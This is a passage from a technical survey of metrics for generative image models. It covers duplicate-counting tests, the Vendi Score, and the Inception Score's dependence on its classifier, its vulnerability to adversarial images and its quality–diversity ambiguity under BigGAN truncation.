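If about half the batches of s images contain a duplicate, the generator has roughly s² different images. For N equally likely images, the chance that a batch contains no duplicate is approximately exp(−s²/(2N)). This equals one half when N = s²/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72 s². In the birthday problem, 23 people give an estimate of 382 days, close to the true 366. The simple rule s² therefore overestimates the number of images somewhat. Any duplicates that the program misses also make the estimate larger.

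Arora and Zhang tested GANs trained on CelebA, which has about 200,000 images of faces. For DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN, batches of about 400 were enough to find duplicates, which implies fewer than 160,000 different faces (about 115,000 by the more exact formula). ALI, a GAN that also learns to map images back to latent vectors, needed batches of 1,000, which implies up to a million. When they enlarged DCGAN's discriminator, the estimated number of faces grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off. This roughly agrees with earlier theory that a discriminator of limited size can fail to detect that a generator produces few different images.

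"Do GANs actually learn the distribution? An empirical study" gives direct evidence against relying on the Inception Score. It tested each CIFAR-10 class separately, using a Stacked GAN with a score of 8.59, the highest known to the researchers. Batches of only 50 automobiles or 50 frogs contained duplicates more than half the time. Reaching that rate took batches of 100 for cats and trucks, and 500 for aeroplanes, birds, deer and ships. A batch size of 50 implies that the network could generate at most about 2,500 different automobiles, compared with 6,000 in CIFAR-10. The nearest training images looked quite different from the duplicates, so the network was repeating new images rather than copying the training data.

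Borji points out that the birthday calculation assumes equally likely images, and Arora and Zhang also discuss the case where some images are more likely than others. If a generator produces one picture 10% of the time and never repeats any other, a batch of 20 has a 61% chance of containing that picture at least twice, and the test would suggest only a few hundred different images. The rate of duplicates actually measures 1/Σp(x)², an effective number of images that is at most 100 in this example. Arora and Zhang reply that such a concentration would itself be a fault.

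Blurred images are a greater practical difficulty. Arora and Zhang could not apply the test to variational autoencoders, an older type of generator, because the hair, eyes and mouths were too blurred to compare. Human inspection also limits the test to small studies. *High Diversity Attribute Guided Face Generation with GANs* (2018) replaced human inspection with FaceNet, a face recognition network, and estimated that a generator trained on 20,000 faces could produce about 60,000 different ones. The estimate then depends on the FaceNet distance below which two faces count as the same.

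### The Vendi Score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, also count an effective number of different images, but they allow for degrees of likeness, so nobody has to decide which pairs are duplicates. The user chooses a similarity function k that is 1 for an image compared with itself. (It must also be positive semidefinite, a condition that keeps the eigenvalues below from being negative.) For n images, the similarities fill an n-by-n table K. Divide every entry by n, compute the eigenvalues λ of the result, which sum to 1, and take the exponential of their entropy:

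Vendi Score = exp( −Σ λ ln λ )

If images in the same group are identical and images in different groups have zero similarity, the eigenvalues are the groups' shares of the set. The score is 1 if all the images are identical and n if every pair has zero similarity.

The example starts with four images of the digit 7. The last two columns of the table extend each case to all ten digits, assuming that images of different digits have zero similarity and that the classifier is always certain.

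| The four 7s | Non-zero eigenvalues | Vendi Score | Vendi Score, ten digits | Inception Score, ten digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four copies of one image | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Two copies of a plain 7, two of a crossed 7, similarity 0.5 between the kinds | 0.75, 0.25 | 1.75 | 17.5 | 10 |
| Four different 7s, similarity 0.5 for every pair | 0.625, 0.125, 0.125, 0.125 | 2.93 | 29.3 | 10 |

The figures in the ten-digit example follow from a theorem of Friedman and Dieng. If samples from different classes have zero similarity, the Vendi Score of the whole set is the exponential of the entropy of the class shares, multiplied by a weighted geometric mean of the scores within the classes. When the classifier is certain of every label, the Inception Score equals the first factor alone.

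Whether a Vendi Score includes within-class variety depends entirely on the similarity function, k. In a test on Stacked MNIST, Friedman and Dieng computed similarity from label distributions, as Σ √(p(y|x) p(y|x′)), so two images with the same label distribution have a similarity of 1, however different the handwriting. Two GANs both produced all 1,000 combinations of digits, but their Vendi Scores were 867 and 747, compared with 944 for the real data. Friedman and Dieng describe this as a finer notion of diversity than counting classes. The lower scores come partly from uneven classes and partly from images with uncertain labels, which overlap with several classes.

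Friedman and Dieng also compared image generators using Inception feature vectors, which retain differences within a class. On photographs of cats, StyleGAN2 (a GAN) had a Vendi Score of 13.55 and ADM (a diffusion model) had 13.09, compared with 15.12 for the real photographs. But ADM had higher recall, at 0.52 compared with 0.43 for StyleGAN2. Friedman and Dieng suggest that ADM may have covered more of the real data while producing many near-duplicates. No generator they tested matched the Vendi Score of its training data.

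Unrealistic images such as random noise can also have a high Vendi Score, and Friedman and Dieng advise using the score together with a measure of quality. The score can also depend on the number of images. *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* (2024) computed it for ImageNet with a Gaussian similarity function and found it still growing at a significant rate with 20,000 images. As a remedy, the paper proposes keeping only a fixed number of eigenvalues. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) suggests that some of the diversity missing from generated images may already be missing from the training sets because they are finite.

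*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) generalises the formula by adding a setting, the order, that controls how much weight rare images carry. Lower orders are more sensitive to rare images. The infinite-order version, which is one divided by the largest eigenvalue, is the most sensitive to duplicates and correlates strongly with a separate measure of memorisation. It cannot detect all memorisation, because a generator that reproduces a varied training set without repeats would look just as varied as the real data.

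A more basic objection comes from *Measuring Diversity* (2024), in which Mironov and Prokhorenkova propose three requirements for a diversity measure. It should rise when objects move further apart, fall when a copy of one object replaces another distinct object, and change continuously. The Vendi Score does not always meet the second. Suppose a set contains three plain 7s with a pairwise similarity of 0.99 and one crossed 7 with no similarity to them. Replacing one of the plain 7s with an exact copy of the crossed one raises the score from 1.81 to 2.03, because the two kinds are now equally common. It is debatable whether this is a defect, since many people consider evenness part of diversity.

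Ban, Roh and colleagues (2026) show in *Geometric Kernel Diversity* that the Vendi Score still does not meet all three requirements when the objects are points in Euclidean space, as feature vectors are. Their alternative places a bump of volume 1 on each point and measures the total volume the bumps cover, counting overlaps once. A duplicate adds nothing to the score, and two points at distance r have a score of 1 + r/√(r² + 4σ²), where σ sets the width of the bumps. They prove that this measure meets all three requirements for such points.

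The Vendi Score is still used, for example in *Diversify Diffusion with Temperature Sampling and Variance-Corrective Time Shifting* (2026), which applies it to diffusion models with features from SSCD, a network for detecting copied images. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues, 2025) tested how well the score matches human judgement on five text-to-image models, which are not GANs. People compared sets of eight images of the same thing, such as apples, for variety in one attribute, such as colour. With the best choice of features, the Vendi Score agreed with their judgements about 65% of the time, and 80% when the two models differed more. In a pilot with sets of four images, people gave the expected answer 82.5% of the time when the question named the attribute and 30% when it did not.

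## What the score takes from its image classifier

The Inception Score is computed only from the label distributions that one particular network assigns to the images. Using a different network changes the score for the same images, even if that network classifies photographs equally well. *A Note on the Inception Score* shows this with three versions of Inception. Each score in the table is the mean over ten splits of 5,000 real images.

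| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet | Score of CIFAR-10 training images | Score of ImageNet validation images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, PyTorch | 77.2% | 9.74 | 63.7 |
| Inception v3, Keras | 77.7% | 10.85 | 65.9 |
| Inception v2, TensorFlow | 75.6% | 11.24 | 63.0 |

Scores for CIFAR-10 differ by up to 1.5 depending on the classifier used. The seven GANs that Zhou and colleagues compare on CIFAR-10 score between 7.72 and 8.91, a range of 1.19, so the choice of classifier can change the score by more than the difference between the worst and best GANs.

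Classifiers with similar accuracy can produce different scores, because accuracy depends only on whether the most probable class is the right one, while the score uses all the probabilities. Suppose a set of images is split equally between two classes, and two classifiers label every image correctly. One always gives the right class a probability of 0.9, and the other always gives it 0.7. The score is 1.44 with the first classifier and 1.09 with the second.

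Barratt and Sharma attribute the differences to small changes in the networks' weights, such as those between two training runs. Their test does not isolate that cause, because the networks also differ in software and, in one case, architecture. But it does show that scores from two papers are comparable only if both used the same network and code.

Using the same network to score every model removes this problem, but the ranking may still depend on which network is used. *StudioGAN* (2022), a benchmark of GANs, repeats its evaluation with SwAV, a network trained on unlabelled images, and with the transformer Swin-T. On a subset of ImageNet, the GANs ReACGAN and BigGAN score 34.83 and 34.47 with SwAV. This 1% difference is smaller than the 3.5% difference between the Keras and PyTorch scores for ImageNet photographs, so another network could plausibly reverse the order.

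The way the score is calculated can make an even larger difference. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, report a score of 232.2 for the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, which is more than three times the figures in the table and much closer to the earlier estimate of 255. The order of the files may explain why the figures in the table are lower. If a program reads the images class by class, each split of 5,000 contains only 100 of the 1,000 classes, which lowers the score sharply.

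### Faces, digits and CIFAR-10

Inception divides its probability among ImageNet's 1,000 classes whatever the image shows, and none of those classes is a human face. According to *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022), the network typically assigns portraits from FFHQ, a collection of face photographs, to accessories such as "bow tie". A face generator's score therefore depends partly on what the people are wearing. If a generator stopped drawing bow ties and sunglasses, its score could fall even if the faces stayed just as good and varied. This may be why real CelebA faces scored only 3.29 in the test described earlier.

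*An Improved Evaluation Framework for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) objects to using ImageNet classifiers on CelebA and on LSUN Bedrooms, a set of bedroom photographs, because each dataset contains only one class of image. The spread over ImageNet classes, which is meant to indicate variety, therefore has no clear meaning for these datasets.

ImageNet has no classes for handwritten digits either. Ben-Yosef and Weinshall conclude that the score cannot evaluate a generator trained on MNIST, because Inception's confidence about a digit may not correlate with how well the digit is drawn. *Uncertainty in Neural Processes* (2020) replaces Inception with a classifier trained on MNIST. For CelebA, it uses a classifier that distinguishes 16 combinations of four attributes, including "smiling" and "young".

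CIFAR-10, on which Salimans and colleagues introduced the score, is an intermediate case. Its ships, dogs and trucks have counterparts in ImageNet, but the images are tiny and the classes do not match. Barratt and Sharma measured the average entropy of the label distributions in bits (one bit is the entropy of a fair coin toss, or 0.693 in the units used so far). The last column gives the number of equally likely classes with the same entropy.

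| Images | Average entropy in bits | Equivalent number of classes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation images | 1.97 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 training images | 4.66 | 25 |
| Random pixels | 6.51 | 91 |

Judged by the entropy of the classifier's predictions, real CIFAR-10 photographs are closer to random pixels than to ImageNet photographs. The score's basic assumption is that low entropy indicates a recognisable object, and Barratt and Sharma doubt that this holds for CIFAR-10 because of this result.

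The same figures give a rough idea of the average label distribution. Since ln IS = H(y) − H(y|x), multiplying the score by the equivalent number of classes per image gives the equivalent number for the whole set. If the entropy and the score come from the same network, a score of 9.74 means that Inception spreads CIFAR-10's ten classes of photograph over the equivalent of about 250. A generator with a more even average label distribution therefore does not necessarily cover CIFAR-10's own classes more evenly.

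Zhou and colleagues found that average entropy differed greatly between CIFAR-10 classes. It was 2.14 nats for trucks and 3.80 nats for birds, equivalent to about 8.5 and 45 equally likely classes. A likely reason is that ImageNet has 59 bird classes, many of which are hard to tell apart at 32 by 32 pixels. A lack of realism cannot explain the gap, because all the images were real photographs.

They also tracked both entropies while training GANs on CIFAR-10. The entropy of the average label distribution, which should rise as the images become more varied, usually fell. Perhaps the early, unrecognisable images had vague label distributions that together covered many ImageNet classes, and the probability then concentrated on fewer classes as the images became clearer. Neither entropy on its own reliably measured quality or diversity in this experiment.

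Barratt and Sharma recommend using the original score only for generators trained on ImageNet, and otherwise replacing Inception with a classifier trained on the same data as the generator. But Zhou and colleagues point out that a classifier with only CIFAR-10's ten classes cannot detect within-class collapse. ImageNet's finer classes can reveal some of it, which they suggest is why Inception could be a good choice for CIFAR-10.

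### The "bizarre" classes

As further evidence of a mismatch, Barratt and Sharma list the ten ImageNet classes that Inception predicts most often for CIFAR-10 images. They call several obscure and describe milk can and fox squirrel as "bizarre". They also define "sorrel" as a garden herb, which would be a strange label for any CIFAR-10 image.

The list looks more sensible alongside ImageNet's own definitions. ImageNet's *1000 synsets for Task 2* lists "sorrel" among the mammals, with the identifier n02389026. DanNet, an online dictionary database, defines that entry as "a horse of a brownish orange to light brown color". The class list also explains "amphibian" as an amphibious vehicle, so the label does not refer to frogs.

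| Predicted class | What it is | Closest CIFAR-10 class |
|---|---|---|
| Moving van | Lorry | Truck |
| Sorrel | Horse | Horse |
| Container ship | Ship | Ship |
| Airliner | Aeroplane | Airplane |
| Threshing machine | Farm machine | Truck, loosely |
| Hartebeest | Antelope | Deer |
| Amphibian | Amphibious vehicle | Automobile or truck |
| Japanese spaniel | Dog | Dog |
| Fox squirrel | Squirrel | None |
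| Milk can | Metal container | None |

Sorrel is ImageNet's only horse class apart from zebra, so it makes sense that the classifier labels many CIFAR-10 horses as sorrels. Only the "squirrel" and "milk can" classes have no plausible counterpart in CIFAR-10.

The list contains no bird, cat or frog, although these make up 30% of CIFAR-10. Barratt and Sharma blame ImageNet's narrow categories, which divide the probability of "cat" among many breeds. This explanation fits birds, which have 59 ImageNet classes, better than domestic cats, which have five, or frogs, which have three. Inception may instead fail to recognise many cats and frogs because the images are so small. The label entropies are therefore better evidence of a mismatch than the list.

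### Unrealistic data with a higher score

Even a classifier that suits the data perfectly has no way to mark an image as unrealistic, because its probabilities always sum to 1 over the classes it knows. The earlier example with single numbers isolates this problem. Its two bell curves, centred on −1 and 1, each have a variance of 2, so the best possible classifier returns

p(y = 1|x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

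This probability is 0.5 at x = 0, 0.73 at x = 1 and 0.99995 at x = 10. It approaches 1 as x grows, although numbers near 10 almost never occur in the real data. Averaging the entropies over different sets of numbers gives the following scores.

| Numbers produced | Score |
|---|---|
| Only −1 and 1, equally often | 1.12 |
| The real data | 1.22 |
| A bell curve centred on 0 with a variance of 20 | 1.53 |
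| Every number from −100 to 100, equally often | 1.97 |
| Only −10 and 10, equally often | 2.00 |

About 99.8% of the real numbers lie between −5 and 5, compared with only 5% of the numbers spread evenly from −100 to 100. Yet the evenly spread numbers score far higher. The centres of the two curves, which are the most typical values of each class, score lower than the real data because they lie close to the boundary between the classes. A high score therefore requires distance from the boundary, whether or not real data are found there. (If the 2 in the original paper is a standard deviation instead of a variance, the real data score 1.12 and the evenly spread numbers 1.94, so the conclusion is the same.)

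In the main comparison by Yang and colleagues, every generator scores at least 256, while the ImageNet validation images score 232.2. Yet people preferred the real photographs to images from the best generator they judged. None of these generators is a GAN, but the score is calculated the same way for all images. Real photographs often show several objects or an unusual view, which makes their label distributions less certain, like those of the numbers near 0.

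### The Mode Score

The formula also ignores how common each class is in the real data, a fault that Borji links to the score's bias towards ImageNet. An early attempt to correct this came from Che, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Mode Regularized Generative Adversarial Networks*. Let t(y) be the distribution of labels in the training data. Their Mode Score is

Mode Score = exp( average over x of KL( p(y|x) ‖ t(y) ) − KL( p(y) ‖ t(y) ) )

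The subtracted divergence appears to penalise a generator that produces classes in different proportions from the real data. A generator that has collapsed to one very bad image gets an Inception Score of 1, the minimum, but Che and colleagues introduced the divergence because they believed such a generator could get a perfect score.

The correction has no effect. Zhou and colleagues proved that the Mode Score always equals the Inception Score. Writing out the two divergences gives

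average over x of KL( p(y|x) ‖ t(y) ) = −H(y|x) − Σ p(y) ln t(y)

KL( p(y) ‖ t(y) ) = −H(y) − Σ p(y) ln t(y)

Subtracting the penalty from the average divergence cancels the sum that contains t(y) and leaves H(y) − H(y|x), the logarithm of the Inception Score. For example, suppose the real classes have shares of 0.8 and 0.2, and the generator is the earlier one, whose images have the label distributions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) equally often. The average divergence from the real shares is 0.591 and the penalty is 0.223. The difference is 0.368, so the Mode Score is 1.44, the same as the Inception Score. Any other real shares would give the same result.

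The Mode Score therefore has all the weaknesses of the Inception Score. However, in their tests on MNIST, Che and colleagues replaced the classifier with a small network trained on the digits, which removed the mismatch with ImageNet.

"Mode Regularized Generative Adversarial Networks", which introduced the Mode Score, acknowledges that the score does not work well for LSUN, which lacks suitable labels, or for CelebA, whose labels do not describe every kind of face. For those datasets, the paper uses a separate discriminator, trained on real and generated images and then run on real images it had not seen. If the discriminator classifies one of these as real with high confidence, the generator probably produces few images like it. Noise in the discriminator's training images kept it from separating the two sets perfectly. This method compares generated images with real ones and estimates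 how much of the real data the generator misses, but not how many different kinds of image it misses.

### The AM Score

Zhou and colleagues proposed a replacement in which the real proportions do matter. Their AM Score, named after activation maximisation, uses a classifier trained on the generator's own dataset:

AM Score = KL( t(y) ‖ p(y) ) + average over x of H(y|x)

Here t(y) is the average label distribution of the training images. Lower scores are better, and the minimum is 0. The divergence measures how far the class proportions are from the real ones, and the entropy measures how uncertain the classifier is about individual images. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, 99.6% of the real samples had an entropy below 0.05, so a generated image with a much higher entropy is unusual compared with real data. With Inception as the classifier, even real trucks and birds differed by 1.66.

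The AM Score penalizes the generator in the earlier example, which raised its Inception Score by dropping the largest of three classes that made up 80%, 10% and 10% of the real data. Its AM Score worsens from 0 to about 5 if the classifier still gives the missing class an average probability of 0.001, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0.

Like the Inception Score, the AM Score does not measure variety within a class, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. A generator that stores one clear picture per class and outputs them in the right proportions gets close to a perfect score of 0. Real images enter the formula only through their average label distribution, so the AM Score cannot detect an unrealistic image that the classifier labels confidently. It also requires labelled training data.

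One of their experiments on CIFAR-10 shows this weakness. They used a variant of AC-GAN whose generator is trained both to fool the discriminator and to make an additional classifier assign each image to its intended class. One class had an average similarity (MS-SSIM) of 0.61 between its images, a sign of severe within-class collapse. When they cut the weight of the classification objective to a tenth, the highest similarity in any class fell to 0.35, and they no longer saw any obvious collapse. But both scores got worse, with the Inception Score falling from 7.41 to 7.19 and the AM Score rising from 0.17 to 0.23. The individual images may have become less recognisable, which would justify part of the change, but neither score reflected the regained variety.

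The two measures also rank two versions of Zhou and colleagues' proposed GAN differently. One version received a fixed class label for each image, and the other chose the target class during training. The version with fixed labels had the better AM Score, 0.05 compared with 0.08, but the worse Inception Score, 8.35 compared with 8.83. Zhou and colleagues suspect that fixed labels caused slight within-class collapse, which improved the average image but reduced variety. The evidence is weak because, although the generator with fixed labels was less sensitive to changes in its latent vector, the highest within-class similarity was 0.36 in both versions.

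### Images made to fool the classifier

A more serious problem for any score of this kind is that small, deliberate changes to an image can make a classifier certain of almost any label. Barratt and Sharma used such changes to build a generator with a nearly perfect Inception Score:

1. Start from a random image.
2. Choose a target class, moving through all 1,000 in turn so that each occurs equally often.
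3. Compute how the target's probability depends on every pixel value.
4. Change each value by 0.001 in the direction that raises the probability.
5. Repeat the last two steps 100 times and output the result.

This gave a score of 986 when it started from random pixels, while the best GANs for CIFAR-10 at the time scored about 9. A second test started from the images of a GAN trained on CIFAR-10 and reached about 900. No pixel value moved by more than 0.1, and the results looked no more natural than the original images.

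*On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*, a 2022 paper by Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues, showed that the opposite is also possible. The team altered real photographs to make Inception's class predictions uncertain, while limiting how far any pixel value could change. The table shows the resulting scores, along with those of noise images that the team adjusted until Inception assigned them to randomly chosen classes.

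| Images | Score, CIFAR-10 | Score, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 11.54 | 250.74 |
| Photographs with changes of at most 0.005 | 2.62 | 3.08 |
| Photographs with changes of at most 0.01 | 2.50 | 2.88 |
| Adjusted noise | 94.87 | 136.82 |

The altered photographs look identical to the originals, but their scores are close to the minimum. The adjusted noise scores eight times as high as real CIFAR-10 photographs. At ImageNet's resolution, the noise reaches only about half the score of real photographs, so this attack was less effective than Barratt and Sharma's. Alfarra and colleagues got misleading values from the Fréchet Inception Distance with similar methods.

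In both studies, a program altered individual images using full access to the classifier. An ordinary GAN is not trained against Inception, so its training does not specifically favor such images. The attacks show that a high score is not sufficient evidence of quality, but they do not show that ordinary GANs' scores are inflated in this way.

### Training for the score and selecting by it

A generator can learn the same trick if its training includes the score. Yang and colleagues demonstrated this in a stress test on a non-adversarial generator that makes an ImageNet picture in one step. A single training step processes too few images to estimate the score, so they estimated it over a queue of recently generated images. They deliberately over-optimized the Inception-based measures by using a learning rate 100 times their usual setting.

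The generator's Inception Score rose from 254.6 to 660, nearly three times that of real photographs. Its FID also improved, from 3.31 to 2.09, but its pictures had obvious artifacts and unnatural colours. FDr⁶, a measure that averages the results of six different networks, worsened from 13.70 to 50.66. Yang and colleagues repeatedly saw other variants produce poor images despite Inception Scores between 500 and 900 and FIDs between 0.9 and 2.1.

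Unlike the earlier attacks, which altered finished images, this one changed the generator's parameters, so the generator itself learned to produce images that scored well with Inception. The test also shows that FID is a limited check on the Inception Score, because both rely on the Inception network and a generator can improve on both while its images get worse.

Most researchers do not train on the score, but many use it to decide when to stop training, which settings to keep or which architecture to publish. Barratt and Sharma argue that such selection also favours images that fool the classifier, although they expect the effect to be significant only if the field optimises the score for a long time. They offer no experiment to support this. Selection is much weaker than direct optimisation because it uses only one number per model, while direct optimisation uses information about how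 to adjust every pixel or parameter to raise the score. The best of ten training runs of the progressively grown GAN scored 0.24 above their mean, while direct optimisation raised CIFAR-10 images to a score of 900.

A more immediate risk is that selecting models by their Inception Scores rewards faults that ordinary training already produces. Researchers who chose between the two AC-GAN variants this way would have kept the one with severe within-class collapse.

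## How one score can stand for different balances of quality and diversity

The logarithm of the Inception Score is the difference between two entropies, H(y) − H(y|x), so different pairs of entropies can give the same score. This is the basis of one of Ben-Yosef and Weinshall's main objections, that a GAN that generates very diverse but poor images can get the same score as one whose images are good but look alike. The score alone therefore cannot show how much diversity a generator has lost in exchange for quality, or the reverse.

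### Equal scores for unequal generators

Take a classifier that knows the ten digits. Generator A draws only the digits 0 to 4, equally often, and so clearly that the classifier is always certain. Its average label distribution covers five classes evenly, so

ln IS = ln 5 − 0 = ln 5

Generator B draws all ten digits equally often, but each image looks as much like the next digit as like its own. Its 3s could be 4s, and its 9s could be 0s. The average label distribution is even over ten classes, and each image's label distribution has an entropy of ln 2. Hence

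ln IS = ln 10 − ln 2 = ln 5

Both generators score exactly 5, although one never draws half the digits and the other never draws a legible one.

Generator C also draws all ten digits. About 70% of its images are perfectly clear, and the rest are scrawls for which the classifier gives every digit a probability of 0.1. It scores 5 as well.

| Generator | H(y) | H(y\|x) | IS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: five digits, all clear | 1.609 | 0 | 5 |
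| B: ten digits, every image ambiguous between two | 2.303 | 0.693 | 5 |
| C: ten digits, 70% clear and 30% unreadable | 2.303 | 0.693 | 5 |

If a generator covers k classes evenly and the classifier splits its probability for each image equally among m of them, the score is k/m. On ImageNet, a generator could score 200 by covering 200 classes with images the classifier is certain about, or by covering all 1,000 classes with images whose probability is split equally among five.

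### Reporting the two entropies separately

Publishing H(y) and H(y|x) instead of their difference would distinguish A from B, but not B from C, because H(y|x) is an average over images. The difference between B and C matters in practice because a user could discard C's scrawls and keep its clear digits, while B has no clear digits.

The two entropies are also imperfect measures of quality and diversity. A low H(y|x) shows that the classifier is confident, but classifiers can be confident about noise. H(y) does not measure variety within a class, so it does not change when a generator repeats one picture per class. It can also be high when there is no diversity. If a generator outputs the same unreadable mark every time, and the classifier gives each digit a probability of 0.1, H(y) is ln 10, as high as for a perfect generator.

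In that example H(y|x) is also ln 10. In general, H(y) cannot be lower than H(y|x), because ln IS is never negative, so the two entropies cannot vary independently. Zhou and colleagues found them strongly correlated on CIFAR-10, so they went back to the formula that does not separate them.

Some of that correlation follows from the identity H(y) = H(y|x) + ln IS. A rise in the score from 7 to 8 adds only 0.13 to ln IS. Real CIFAR-10 birds, however, have an average label entropy 1.66 higher than real trucks, so replacing trucks that make up a tenth of a generator's output with birds would raise H(y|x) by about 0.17. If the score stayed the same, H(y) would rise by the same amount, and a reader might mistake the switch from trucks to birds for a loss of quality and a gain in diversity.

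Zhou and colleagues found no evidence that the score measures quality directly. They suggest that it may appear to do so because, in practice, generators with more diverse output usually make better images as well. This is plausible when comparing a failed training run with a successful one, but not when someone adjusts a trained generator to improve quality by reducing diversity.

A higher score does not always mean greater diversity. A generator that draws six digits perfectly scores 6, more than generator B, but covers fewer digits. *iADD* (2026), a paper on diffusion models, still treats a higher score as a sign of both better quality and greater diversity. It also replaces Inception with CLIP, a network that matches pictures to text, and converts CLIP's feature vectors into probabilities. The entries of a feature vector do not stand for classes, so low entropy no longer indicates a recognisable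 object.

### One generator, many scores

Ben-Yosef and Weinshall also showed that a single trained GAN can get very different scores. Their generator, GM-GAN, draws its latent vectors from a mixture of Gaussians. After training it, they multiplied the covariance of each Gaussian by a factor σ and computed the Inception Score at different values of σ, without changing the network.

They did this with one model trained on CIFAR-10 and another trained on STL-10, a set of somewhat larger photographs that also has ten classes. Both models were trained at σ = 1 but scored best at a σ well below 1. The generator was trained most often on latent vectors near the centre of the Gaussian, so these vectors tend to produce better but less diverse images.

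This makes it harder to compare two GANs by their scores. In the same paper, the best version of GM-GAN without class labels scores 5.98 on CIFAR-10, compared with 5.71 for an ordinary GAN. A gap of this size could mean that one generator is better, or only that the two balance quality and diversity differently at the settings used.

As σ shrinks, the ordinary GAN's score eventually stops rising and falls. Ben-Yosef and Weinshall noticed that most of its images at low values of σ belonged to a single class, which lowers H(y). A generator that receives a class label along with its latent vector avoids this limit because it can keep producing every class equally often, even as the images within each class become more alike.

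### Truncation in BigGAN

BigGAN generates each image from a class label and a latent vector. In *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) trained it with latent vectors drawn from a normal distribution, then generated images with truncated vectors, redrawing any entry whose magnitude exceeded a threshold. As the threshold approaches zero, the latent vectors become nearly identical, and BigGAN makes almost the same picture every time for a given label. Lowering the threshold therefore gradually makes BigGAN resemble a generator that stores one photograph per class, which would get a nearly perfect Inception Score.

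The table gives results for BigGAN on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, from no truncation to the amount that maximises the Inception Score. FID worsens when either quality or diversity is poor.

| Truncation | Inception Score | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 142.3 | 8.7 |
| Amount with the best FID | 178.0 | 7.7 |
| Amount that matches the score of real validation images | 233.1 | 9.3 |
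| Amount with the highest score | 291 | 25 |

Moderate truncation improves both the Inception Score and FID, presumably because it removes many bad images and little of the variety. With more truncation, the Inception Score keeps rising but FID gets worse. Brock and colleagues explain that the Inception Score does not penalise a lack of variety in a generator that receives class labels, whereas FID does.

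The amount of truncation also affects how much a new model seems to improve on earlier ones. The paper's abstract compares a score of 166.5, at 128 by 128 pixels, with the previous record of 52.52. The higher score belongs to BigGAN-deep, a version with more layers, at the truncation where its score matches that of real images. Without truncation BigGAN-deep scores 124.5, so more than a third of the gain comes from a setting that anyone can change after training. Its FID is better without truncation, at 5.7 compared with 7.4. Brock and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how best to compare models with adjustable truncation with earlier ones, and reported results at several settings along with complete curves.

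Truncation works better on some generators than on others. Some of the larger models produced images with saturated colours when given truncated vectors. Truncation worked on only 16% of the models trained without a penalty on similarity between the network's filters, compared with 60% of those trained with one.

Brock and colleagues also report that on JFT-300M, a much larger collection of labelled photographs, the score usually peaked at a moderate threshold, between 0.5 and 1, instead of rising steadily. For this test they used a classifier trained on JFT-300M instead of ImageNet. They suspect that the score peaked there because JFT-300M's classes are more varied than ImageNet's and many of its pictures show several objects. Perhaps the most typical image of such a class is hard to recognise, so generating more images like it no longer makes the classifier more certain.

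### A full set of numbers for truncation

Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, tested the effect of the lost variety by training a new classifier only on generated images. They replaced every ImageNet training photograph with an image that BigGAN-deep generated for the same class, then measured how often the classifier correctly labelled real photographs. The table shows some of their results at 256 by 256 pixels; lower settings mean stronger truncation.

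| Images | Inception Score | FID | Accuracy of the new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep, setting 0.2 | 339.1 | 20.75 | 5.1% |
| BigGAN-deep, setting 0.5 | 316.3 | 14.37 | 15.7% |
| BigGAN-deep, setting 0.8 | 258.7 | 9.24 | 32.9% |
| BigGAN-deep, setting 1.0 | 214.6 | 7.42 | 39.1% |
| BigGAN-deep, setting 1.5 | 109.4 | 11.78 | 42.7% |
| BigGAN-deep, setting 2.0 | 49.5 | 28.67 | 41.0% |
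| Photographs compressed and restored by VQ-VAE-2 | 203.9 | 8.69 | 69.9% |
| Real training photographs | 331.8 | 2.47 | 73.1% |

(Brock and colleagues report 171.4 for the same kind of model without truncation. Settings of 1.5 and 2 therefore probably draw latent vectors from a wider distribution than in training.)

The same network scores anywhere from 50 to 339, depending on the truncation setting. Across the settings, the correlation between the Inception Score and the new classifier's accuracy is −0.86, so the images with the best scores were generally the worst for training. Poor image quality can also lower accuracy, which may explain the slight drop between settings 1.5 and 2. But strong truncation is supposed to make individual images better, so the fall in accuracy to 5% must come mainly from lost variety. Ravuri and Vinyals attribute the mismatch between score and accuracy to the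 score's insensitivity to variety within a class.

A generator can match the score of real images without having a realistic balance of quality and diversity. The real training photographs score 332, which BigGAN-deep would match at a setting between 0.2 and 0.5. A classifier trained on images generated at that setting would correctly label at most about one in six real photographs, compared with nearly three in four for a classifier trained on the real photographs.

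The restored photographs are a real example of what generators A and B illustrate. VQ-VAE-2, a non-adversarial model, compressed and reconstructed real photographs, and the results looked nearly identical to the originals. They score 204, close to BigGAN-deep's 215 at setting 1.0, and the two sets have similar FIDs. Yet only the restored photographs preserved almost all the variety a classifier needs. Small distortions from the compression probably made Inception's predictions less certain and lowered the photographs' score.

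When Ravuri and Vinyals added generated images to the real training set instead of replacing it, strong truncation worked best. Some of the lowest truncation settings raised the classifier's top-5 accuracy, the share of photographs whose correct class is among its five best guesses, by about 0.2 percentage points. The real photographs already supplied variety, so the quality of the added images mattered more than their diversity.

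Results at a single truncation setting can mislead, so some papers plot FID against the Inception Score over the whole range of truncation. *LOGAN* (2019) improves GAN training by optimising the latent vectors. Without truncation, one version of its model scored about the same as BigGAN-deep, but its scores were better as truncation increased. Comparing the two models only without truncation would have missed this difference.

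### Guidance in diffusion models

Diffusion models have a similar setting, called guidance. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, introduced a version that relies on a classifier trained on noisy images. At every step from noise to picture, the sampler nudges the image in the direction that makes the classifier more confident of the intended class. In theory, guidance of strength w changes the probability of an image x of class c to

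p(x|c) · p(c|x)^w, rescaled so that the total is 1

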